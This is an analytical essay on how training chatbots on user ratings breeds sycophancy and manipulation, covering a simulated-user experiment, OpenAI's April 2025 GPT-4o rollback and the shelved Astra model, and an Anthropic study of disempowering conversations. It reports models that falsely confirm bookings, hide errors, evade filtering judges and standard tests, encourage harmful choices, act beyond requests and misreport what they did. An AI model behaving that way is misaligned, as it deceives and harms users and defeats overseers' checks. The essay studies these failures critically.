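Suppose approval among the susceptible 2% rises from 0.3 to 0.9, while approval among everyone else stays at 0.7. Overall approval rises by 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, from 0.692 to 0.704.

That looks like a small but worthwhile improvement. Companies report smaller ones as successes. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that training a video recommendation system on users' reactions raised watch time by 0.6% and time in the app by 0.3%. An A/B test wouldn't reveal the problem either. With about 24,000 ratings per version, it would probably confirm that the rise was real, and the company would release the new version.

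Breaking the results down by type of user doesn't help much in finding the harm. Even a company that knew who the 2% were would see that their approval had tripled, and might conclude that the new version was especially good for them. Someone has to read the conversations or find out what happened to the users afterwards.

The harm would have been even harder to see in the experiment's own ratings than in the invented ones. If 2% of users were susceptible, the overall average would have risen from 6.74 to 7.13. Only 0.04 of that 0.39 rise would have come from the susceptible users. The rest would have come from independent users, who liked the new replies slightly better, so the new version would have looked like an improvement even without the ratings from the people it harmed.

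The OneRec developers prefer training directly on people's reactions, partly because it avoids a reward model's errors. Training this way would not prevent the harm here, because the reactions themselves reward it.

### Two remedies and how they backfired

Williams and colleagues first added general safety data, made up of good and bad answers from two public collections. Even when this was 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

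They then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. In one version, they asked the judge a simple question about harm, and in another they gave it a long list of principles. In a third, the judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed everything above 2. In a fourth, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm but did not eliminate it, and no version was clearly the best.

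Filtering could stop the model from falsely confirming bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but was worried about reading subtitles. The model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a short film first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed. The judge could see the error, and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception, but it still missed many replies of this kind. Checking the assistant's claims against the log would miss them too, because the model hadn't claimed that the booking succeeded. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole. As long as concealment earns higher ratings from users, blocking one form of it encourages another.

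In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the trained model still produced harmful replies. The researchers suspect that the model extrapolated from the conversations that remained. For example, a smoker might rate "I'm not here to judge you" higher than advice about quitting. Both replies are mild enough to pass the filter, but training on the difference makes the model discourage smoking less, and it may continue in that direction until it recommends smoking. If this explanation is right, designers have to remove unacceptable answers and also check which acceptable ones get the best ratings.

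A listener at the talk asked whether a company could identify users susceptible to manipulation and leave them out of the training data. Carroll had no definite answer but thought the trained model might already contain the information needed to identify them. Leaving these users out would remove the reward for exploiting them, but it would also remove their legitimate complaints and require the company to keep a record of which customers it considered susceptible.

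With paid raters, it is harder for a model to single out the most susceptible people, because it usually has no information about who will judge its answer. But it can still learn tricks that work on most raters.

### What standard tests missed

The researchers ran three publicly available tests on the trained models, and higher scores are worse on all three. The first measures how much a user's suggestion changes the model's answer to a quiz question. The second measures how much its opinion of a poem or an argument depends on the user's opinion. The third measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic.

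| Model | Quiz answers | Opinions of work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. This isn't surprising, because the test prompts contain no user profiles that could show the user is susceptible. The safety data improved all three scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. A company that relied on these tests would have picked the model trained with safety data as the safest of the five.

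An obvious improvement is to run the same tests with susceptible users' profiles attached. In replies to readers of the online summary, the researchers predicted that this would produce much worse scores. They also thought a company could afford to run tests regularly with each user's stored profile, though these tests would probably miss some of the harm.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues told a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning occasionally described exploiting the user but usually presented the harmful advice as good for them. In an extreme case, where the profile described thousands of doctors as certain that a drug would kill the user, only one of 20 replies advised against taking it.

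### Whether real users would have the same effect

The main objection is that the researchers built the result into the simulated users. In the overspending variant, for example, they told the rating model that susceptible users wanted approval for their spending and that independent users wanted the chatbot to discourage it. The experiment therefore provides evidence about what training does when some users reward harmful advice, but not about how many real users reward it.

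It is also debatable whether the therapy results amount to manipulation. The susceptible users wanted approval from the start and rewarded only that, so the model was pandering to them more than changing their minds. The term fits the advice setting better, because those users were undecided.

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of such users. They expect one because people like validation, rate answers before the consequences appear, and can't see everything an assistant does, and because a few may deliberately reward bad behaviour. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. They think users would be easier to exploit than annotators, so the study probably understates the problem.

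This is a good reply to the claim that such training could never be dangerous. It is less convincing about the 2% result, which also depends on the model having a clear sign of which users are susceptible. Wen's annotators misjudged whether answers were correct, which is very different from rewarding encouragement to take drugs. Real users also give thumbs ratings less often and less consistently than the simulated ones, so a model would learn from them more slowly. ChatGPT's April 2025 update suggests that real approval can make a model more flattering, but not that it would make a model go as far as the one in this experiment.

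The booking result depends least on unusual users, because almost anyone would be pleased by a confirmation they had no reason to doubt. But the booking system unrealistically failed every time, which gave the model far more practice at hiding errors than a working product would.

The researchers repeated the experiment with three Gemma 2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in those too. All of these models are now old. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes newer experiments on public policy, finance and health with human participants in the United States, Britain and India, which extend tests that Google had published for Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and whether participants' beliefs and decisions changed. A company could use such tests to see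 whether a new version of its model has become more manipulative, but they don't establish whether training on users' ratings was the cause.

Susceptibility may also be less fixed than the simulated profiles imply. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found in experiments that it varied with the wording and the situation, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. If so, a model would find it harder to identify susceptible people from a stored profile and would have to rely more on the conversation. But the harm could reach many more people. If every user were susceptible in a random 2% of chats, about 64% of users would have at least one such chat in their first 50.

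## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: user metrics against expert testers

The year after Williams and colleagues published their experiment with simulated users, OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT partly on real users' thumbs ratings. It did well in an A/B test, but some of the company's expert testers thought it felt wrong. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users too much.

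OpenAI published two explanations of the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. OpenAI hasn't published the test results, so nobody outside the company knows how large the update's advantage was.

### How OpenAI chose the update

ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o. For the April update, engineers made many candidate versions, each trained slightly differently. They A/B tested the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety with some users. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

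According to Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Turley recalls that some colleagues couldn't see why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT at all. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure of success at the company.

HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway. In its longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company says the test results were good and the only evidence against release was some testers' subjective impressions.

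Users began to complain immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

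That version, GG, dated from late March and had a milder form of the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already written that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI still returned hundreds of millions of people to GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

### How several small changes could add up

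OpenAI trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning with several rewards, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It doesn't say what the primary reward measures.

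A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one, and the honest answer's total reward is 0.10 higher. Each of three changes to the training reduces that lead by 0.04. If training also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as Meta's training on hearts did, then fully trained

odds of an honest answer = starting odds × e^(lead/β)

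where β is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes even starting odds and a β of 0.02.

| Changes included | Honest answer's lead | Honest answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 99% |
| Any one | 0.06 | 95% |
| Any two | 0.02 | 73% |
| All three | −0.02 | 27% |

An engineer who tried one change at a time would see honest answers fall from 99% to 95%, and might well accept that drop in return for a better memory. With all three changes together, the model flatters most of the time. The figures are invented, and OpenAI may combine its rewards differently, but the example shows why testing each change separately isn't enough.

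OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, but none of its tests measured sycophancy. As Fortune pointed out that week, the Model Spec already instructed the model that an assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". OpenAI's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI's lack of one in 2025 is hard to excuse on technical grounds.

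### Training on head-to-head choices

Teams at OpenAI concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't fully explain the flattery, because GG was too flattering a month before the update that introduced it. Willison, a software developer, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on these ratings before. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, so the company may have already trained on them in some other form.

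ChatGPT was also already collecting users' preferences by showing people two answers and asking them to pick one, millions of times a day. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported for the Wall Street Journal that a shift towards relying on user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. People involved in the training told the Journal that GPT-4o had learned from people's choices between the two answers, through a method known internally as LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

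Asking users to choose between two answers has an advantage over asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, because the same person judges both answers to the same request and it doesn't matter whether that person is generous or hard to please. But users still judge the answers on the spot, usually without checking them, and may prefer the more flattering one.

With this much data, even a slight preference for flattery is easy to learn. Suppose 51% of people pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers. With a million choices, the margin of error is only about 0.1 percentage points, so the preference is clear. A standard reward model would score the flattering answer 0.04 higher, because ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04. If nothing else in the reward opposed it, training with the β of 0.02 used above would raise the share of flattering answers from 50% to 88%. The share would rise far above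 51% because reinforcement learning favours the higher-scoring answer rather than reproducing the split among users.

According to the Journal, early versions of GPT-4o that were heavily trained on user signals hardly improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Users may have been rewarding flattery, or they may have liked clearer explanations, which such tests don't measure. When people strongly prefer a model that is no better at science or reasoning, it is worth finding out why.

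Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because GPT-4o was so popular. The warnings are better evidence of foresight than a feeling that something was off, because they named a cause in advance. The number of employees who gave them and the harm they expected are not public.

### Why users' signals disagreed

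Users gave OpenAI three kinds of evidence about the update. In the A/B test, they preferred HH's answers and returned more often. In ordinary use, they tended to favour agreeable answers in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training on those ratings rewarded flattery. After the release, many complained publicly that ChatGPT was flattering them.

The agreement between the first two was weaker support for HH than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The ratings were not an independent check, because the training had rewarded them, just as Cursor's had rewarded acceptance. Whether users came back each day was a more independent measure, but a chatbot could easily improve that too by telling people their ideas are brilliant.

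The complaints are harder to reconcile with the test. People were complaining within a day or two, so the main reason can't be that they gradually tired of praise they liked at first. That may still have contributed, since OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

A better explanation is that people recognise flattery more easily when they compare the responses they received. Someone who hears that their business plan is excellent may believe it. If ten friends have all heard the same about their own plans, including one for soggy cereal, the praise is no longer evidence that a plan is good. Participants in an A/B test can't make this comparison because they see and rate only their own conversations.

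The complainers may also have been a minority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a version that annoyed only 2% would annoy 10 million, enough to fill social media with complaints for days even if the other 98% were happy. That version would still succeed in an A/B test, because the test gives a mild preference the same weight as a furious objection.

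OpenAI was right to withdraw HH even if most users liked it. The objection to flattery is that it gives people bad advice, even when they enjoy it. The complaints were useful because they included examples that anyone at OpenAI could read and check against the Model Spec.

### Whether the testers knew or guessed

The testers objected to the update and OpenAI soon withdrew it, but this one success doesn't establish that companies should trust their testers. Testers who think most new versions feel slightly off will usually be right when one fails.

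The value of a warning depends on how often the testers are wrong. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones. If they also object to 40% of the good ones, only 18% of the updates they object to will be bad. If they object to just 5% of the good ones, 64% will be bad. OpenAI would have good reason to delay a release in the second case and much less in the first.

Published accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. Each side also has an interest in its version, since OpenAI's decision is easier to defend if the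 warning was vague, and the testers look better if it was specific.

If the Times's sources are right, the testers probably did have insight. They objected to excessive praise, and users then complained about the same thing. A lucky guess would be unlikely to match so closely. The team had also spent years making ChatGPT warmer and had no obvious bias against a friendly model, which makes insight more likely. Luck is a much more plausible explanation if, as OpenAI says, a few testers sensed that something was slightly off.

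OpenAI could settle the question for future releases by having each tester record, before seeing any A/B results, what was wrong with a version, which prompts revealed it, and how confident they were that it would harm or annoy users. The records would also have to include versions that testers approved. GG would be an especially useful entry because it was also too flattering, so if the testers passed it without comment, they missed the same fault a month earlier.

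Such a record would take years to become informative. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and someone who objected to one of them at random would have a 20% chance of picking the bad one. The company could learn faster by giving testers pairs of unlabelled versions, some with a known fault, and counting how often they found the fault.

In April 2025, OpenAI also had a quicker option, which was to measure the behaviour that worried its testers. It describes only a choice between trusting the numbers and trusting the testers. Someone could have written a set of bad business plans, given them to the old and new versions, and counted how many each endorsed. If the old version endorsed 20% and the new one 40%, about 80 plans would have been enough to detect the difference by the usual sample-size formula. Two people could have read the answers in a day. This test might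 not have caught every form of flattery, but it would have taken little effort to run before a release to 500 million people.

### Harm too rare for a small test

The most serious consequences of a flattering chatbot affect few people. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't be attributed to HH alone, because it was in full use for only a few days. GG and other versions were in use for much longer.

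OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations from after August 2025. It estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These percentages don't show how many people would have been ill anyway. Mental health professionals told the Times that the company may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range is an estimate of how many people might be vulnerable, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure.

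*Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a data scientist's essay on the Times report, points out that a 5% relative change in the rate of psychosis or mania would affect tens of thousands of people. On OpenAI's figures, the number would be 28,000. The essay also suggests that a company this large can probably measure such effects in vulnerable groups with high precision.

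OpenAI could detect a rise in signs of distress among users, but not with a test like the one it ran in April. To detect a 5% relative rise from a rate of 0.07%, it would need about 9 million users for each version, and OpenAI says it runs these tests with a small number of users. It would also have to search conversations for signs of distress, and at that time its investigators were searching only for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. Counting return visits would not reveal the problem, because a person who is losing touch with reality may well use the chatbot every day.

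OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use was a bad sign. With researchers at MIT, it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it is a good reason not to treat more use as proof of benefit.

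The safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team. OpenAI dropped the idea and returned to it only months later, after reports of severe harm. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but a reminder takes little work to add and is easy to remove, so it needed much less evidence than a claim that ChatGPT makes people ill.

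### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more likely to push back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

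Many users hated the change. They said GPT-5 was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again and that Altman admitted the company had botched the launch. Platformer reported that OpenAI spent the following week reversing many of its original decisions and began to acknowledge publicly how attached some people were to particular models.

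OpenAI's designers were right to make the model less agreeable, but they misjudged what people would miss. They seem to have thought of the new model as a better tool that could replace the old one overnight. For some users, much of the old model's value lay in its tone and familiarity. A test of which model gives better answers wouldn't reveal this, because the people taking it don't have to give up a model they are used to.

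The protests don't show that GPT-4o was good for the people who wanted it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew attached to a relationship-seeking model that left them sadder when conversations ended. People can also want a warm chatbot without wanting flattery, just as a friend can be kind about a terrible idea for a cafe and still advise against opening it.

OpenAI tried to offer warmth as a separate setting. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with feedback about GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" in mind. Users can now pick a tone such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. This is sensible, because the people who complained in April that ChatGPT was gushing were probably not the ones who complained in August that it was cold, and no single default could have pleased both. But those most harmed by constant validation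 may also be the most likely to turn the warmth up, so OpenAI still has to decide how far even the friendliest setting may go in agreeing with them.

In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite pleas from its admirers. One of them wrote that every model could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Fortune describes the group as small, but DT Next's *High-wire act* puts the number of regular ChatGPT users in 2026 at more than 900 million. If one in a thousand of them felt this way, that would be over 900,000 people.

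OpenAI gave way to complaints in April and August 2025 but not the following February. It couldn't have decided which complaints to accept by counting them. The April complaints identified bad answers, while those in August and February mostly described a loss. That loss was real, but OpenAI could reduce it by giving notice and offering a similar tone, without keeping the old model indefinitely.

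### The push for more daily users

The safer model was less popular than OpenAI wanted. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", writing to staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* explains that orange is the middle level on OpenAI's internal urgency scale, between yellow and red.

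Altman declared a "code red" in early December. OpenAI delayed its plans for advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant so that staff could work on ChatGPT. Newsday lists speed, reliability and personalisation among the planned improvements, none of which requires flattery. But in the memo, Altman also asked for "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues took this to mean more training on one-click feedback, the source of the trouble in April. They report that such training had greatly increased the number of daily users, and that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefit.

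OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is a reasonable inference when people return for help with spreadsheets, but a weak one when they return for reassurance, and the daily total doesn't distinguish between the two. OpenAI had its own rule against optimising for unhelpful time on site, so it needed a way to tell which kind of use had grown.

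OpenAI could have pursued the 5% target without sacrificing users' interests, since faster answers or fewer errors could also bring people back. *Turning a big dial* warns, much as Paleka did, that the easy way to reach such a target is to make the chatbot more agreeable again. By then OpenAI had tests for sycophancy, which it hadn't had in April, and it could have required every version that raised daily use to do no worse on them. It is unclear whether it did. Even with such a rule, engineers under deadline pressure would have a reason to look for forms of agreeableness that the tests didn't cover.

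### What can now stop a release

Before April 2025, OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but a chatbot that flattered everyone could pass them because they mostly measured whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, mainly to track its overall progress.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try new versions early. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference, so it now promised to explain even subtle changes and their known limitations.

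The volunteers may be less helpful than they sound, because people who sign up to test an early version of ChatGPT are likely to be enthusiasts, and their opinions may differ from those of someone who asks it for advice about a divorce. Still, they would know they were judging a new version and could describe what was wrong with it, which participants in an ordinary A/B test rarely do.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex after researchers raised concerns about the model's behaviour during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet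 the Bar'*.

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, adds that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. User ratings would be a poor way to find this fault, as they were with the false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The model was also better than its predecessors at doing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a more capable product. Under the rules OpenAI described for early 2025, a bad result on a deception test would not normally have blocked the launch.

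Other checks have appeared since 2025. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, said in trial testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Astra announcement, argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing an advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes alignment tests when the company's staff start using a model. These measures are mainly about powerful agents that might escape control or act without permission, and a model could satisfy them while still praising its users' business plans far too highly.

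The Astra decision was also easier than the one in April 2025, because Jain could point to tests on which the model had done worse than its predecessor. In April 2025, the tests and the A/B results were good, and the only warning came from people who disliked how the model talked. OpenAI has promised to stop a release on that kind of evidence too, but it didn't need such evidence to cancel Astra.

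## Claude: what users' thumbs-up ratings reward

More is public about users' ratings of Claude than about the ratings behind OpenAI's April 2025 update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude might be distorting people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They also examined over 500,000 rated conversations from the previous year and found that users generally liked such exchanges.

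### Three risks to a user's judgement

The researchers call a conversation disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgements away from what they really care about, or leads them to act against their own values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measure the risk of these outcomes. Anthropic's example is someone deciding whether to quit a job.

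| Risk | Example | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude gives the person a false idea of how well they would suit other jobs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210 |
| Value judgement distortion | The person starts to put pay and titles above the creative work they care about | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 190 |
| Action distortion | The person sends a cover letter exactly as Claude wrote it, though it leaves out why they want the job | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 110 |

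In the severe cases, some people thought relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude told them this was "CONFIRMED". It declared users' partners toxic or narcissistic, and it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, with advice on how many hours to wait first. Even the most common severe risk, reality distortion, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases.

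Moderate cases are more ordinary, such as a user repeatedly asking "what should I do" about important decisions. They make up about 84% of the reality cases and 98% of the action cases in the table. The analysis of ratings combined moderate and severe cases, so its results probably reflect everyday advice more than delusions.

A small Claude model discarded the 93% of conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as requests for help with code, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the other 110,233 from "none" to "severe". To check Opus, one person labelled 50 conversations for the three risks and four related factors, such as how vulnerable the user seemed. Opus chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a loose test, because there are only four levels and confusing "mild" with "moderate" is enough to put a conversation in the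 wrong group.

Fifty conversations are also too few to measure rare false alarms. If Opus wrongly rated 0.5% of the 110,233 conversations as severe for reality distortion, about 550 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases it found, nearly half, would be false. The rates in the table are therefore rough. Random errors matter less when comparing ratings, since they would usually make the risky and ordinary groups look more alike.

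### How users rated these conversations

Claude's users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under any reply, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. The researchers analysed 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, 79.8% of which had a thumbs-up. For each of the three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe level got a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it isn't only because people who discuss their relationships rate more generously than programmers do.

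Timing may explain some of the difference. The shares of thumbs up and of risky conversations both rose during the year, but Sharma and colleagues compared risky conversations with the average for the whole period. Thumbs up made up about 77% of ratings until April 2025 and 83% from May to October. If risky conversations were three times as common in the later months, they would average about 81% thumbs up even if users were indifferent to the risk. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this effect.

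The researchers don't know why risky conversations became more common. New models may have played a part, or users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. Claude's coding may also have improved enough that fewer programmers complained, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.92 between the monthly share of rated conversations that were about mental health and the share that were risky. This adds little, since any two figures that rise steadily over the same 14 months will be strongly correlated.

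A more serious limitation is that users saw no alternative answer, so someone who liked hearing that their partner was manipulative might also have given a thumbs-up to a balanced reply. The classification also covers the whole conversation up to the rating, so a user could get bad advice about a sister in the tenth message and give a thumbs-up for a recipe in the thirtieth. As with the other products, the people who rate conversations are self-selected.

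Sharma and colleagues conclude only that if users noticed these risks and disliked them, the ratings would probably reflect it. The data support this conclusion, but they are weaker evidence that users prefer a risky answer to a safer one, because showing that requires comparing answers to the same question.

### When users notice the harm

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations suggested that a user had adopted a false belief because of Claude, and 0.018% suggested that a user had acted on what Claude said and regretted it. Users often regretted messages to former partners or relatives. People who had sent Claude's drafts wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

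Rated conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still got more thumbs up than average, but those in which users had acted against their own values got far fewer.

A simple explanation is that people notice some harms more easily than others. A user who gets an angry reply from an ex will notice it, and can remember that Claude wrote the message that provoked it. But a false belief feels like a true one to the person who holds it. Someone who thinks the neighbours are spying on them will consider Claude helpful for agreeing, and would have to realise that the neighbours aren't spying before they could mark the answer as wrong.

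The gap in ratings supports this explanation less than it seems to, because the definitions partly create the gap. The researchers counted a harmful action only if the user expressed regret and connected it to Claude, and such a user is unlikely to press thumbs-up. They also counted remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs of a false belief, and users who say such things are likely to give a good rating. Better evidence is that after people acted on their false beliefs, some lost money or damaged their relationships, yet most continued to believe.

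Ratings were also well below average where users had apparently adopted Claude's value judgements against their own. This result is the least reliable, because the researchers found no such case in the 1.5 million conversations. They had also found no real example while developing the classifier, so they couldn't check whether it could recognise one.

The company may never learn that users regret something, even when they feel it strongly. Suppose 1,000 people ask Claude to write a difficult message, and 100 of them rate the draft immediately, 85 with a thumbs-up. A month later, 300 of the 1,000 wish they hadn't sent the message, but only 15 return to the conversation to say so. The company's data would contain 85 thumbs-up ratings and 15 expressions of regret, but no record of the other 285 people's regret.

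### What a trained reward model prefers

Anthropic doesn't have to train Claude directly on users' thumbs ratings, so Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations ending in a message that invited a risky answer, such as a plea to confirm a suspicion, and kept the 360 that most often led to risky answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which were risky. The reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, the same selection method that Chai used.

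Suppose 40% of the possible answers to a prompt are risky, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring answer from a sample of them. If it always scored risky answers lower, it would pick one only when every answer in the sample was risky, which would happen 2.6% of the time with four answers and almost never with 32. If it always scored risky answers higher, it would pick one 87% of the time with four answers. If risk had no effect on its scores, it would pick a risky answer 40% of the time, whatever the sample size.

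Anthropic's reward model behaved much like the one that ignores risk. Giving it more answers to choose from didn't much change the share of risky choices. It may have scored risky and safe answers about the same, or scored risky answers higher on some prompts and safe answers higher on others. Either way, training Claude on this reward alone would probably not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't fix it.

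The result is milder than users' thumbs-up ratings would suggest. Training in honesty and harmlessness may have offset some of users' preference for risky answers, but the researchers would need to test a reward model trained only on users' ratings to find out. The prompts were also artificial, and the researchers chose them because they were likely to produce risky answers.

In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten by early afternoon has a report due at five o'clock and asks Claude to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat something immediately, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best, and ends by asking which option seems more doable. The reward model scored the direct answer at 0.84 and the other at −0.14. Under the usual formula for comparing two answers, these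 scores predict that about 73% of raters would prefer the direct one.

Sharma and colleagues count the direct answer as disempowering, but most people would probably find it more helpful, because the user is too tired to think, has asked for a decision, and needs lunch. They acknowledge that the model grading the answers sometimes rated identical advice differently only because one version included a phrase like "but you know best". Training Claude to add such phrases would improve its score without protecting anyone.

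### Whether deferring is harmful

Users may have good reasons to let Claude decide. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't consider deference harmful in itself. Patients defer to doctors about treatment, and many people would rather have help with a condolence letter than send a clumsy one. Anthropic found that users in the risky conversations usually asked for scripts and verdicts, and that Claude rarely pushed them towards anything.

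The researchers' definition of harm also depends on their own values. They believe people must discover their values for themselves, but someone from a family that makes important decisions together may see nothing wrong with asking for a moral judgement. The classifier may also mark a message Claude wrote as a risk because the user wrote so little of it, even if it expresses exactly what the user means.

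But deferring to an adviser makes sense only if the adviser knows enough. A doctor can examine the patient and order tests. When a user asks whether their boyfriend is manipulative, Claude hears only the user's account. The user presumably wants to know the truth, and may give a thumbs-up to a confident "yes" without realising it is a guess.

It would therefore help to ask whether users would still want the answer if they knew what it was based on. The hungry user almost certainly would, but the one with the boyfriend might not, especially if they were about to end the relationship because of the answer. Neither a thumbs-up nor the researchers' classifier can settle this, since the user and the classifier both rate the conversation without information about what the boyfriend is like.

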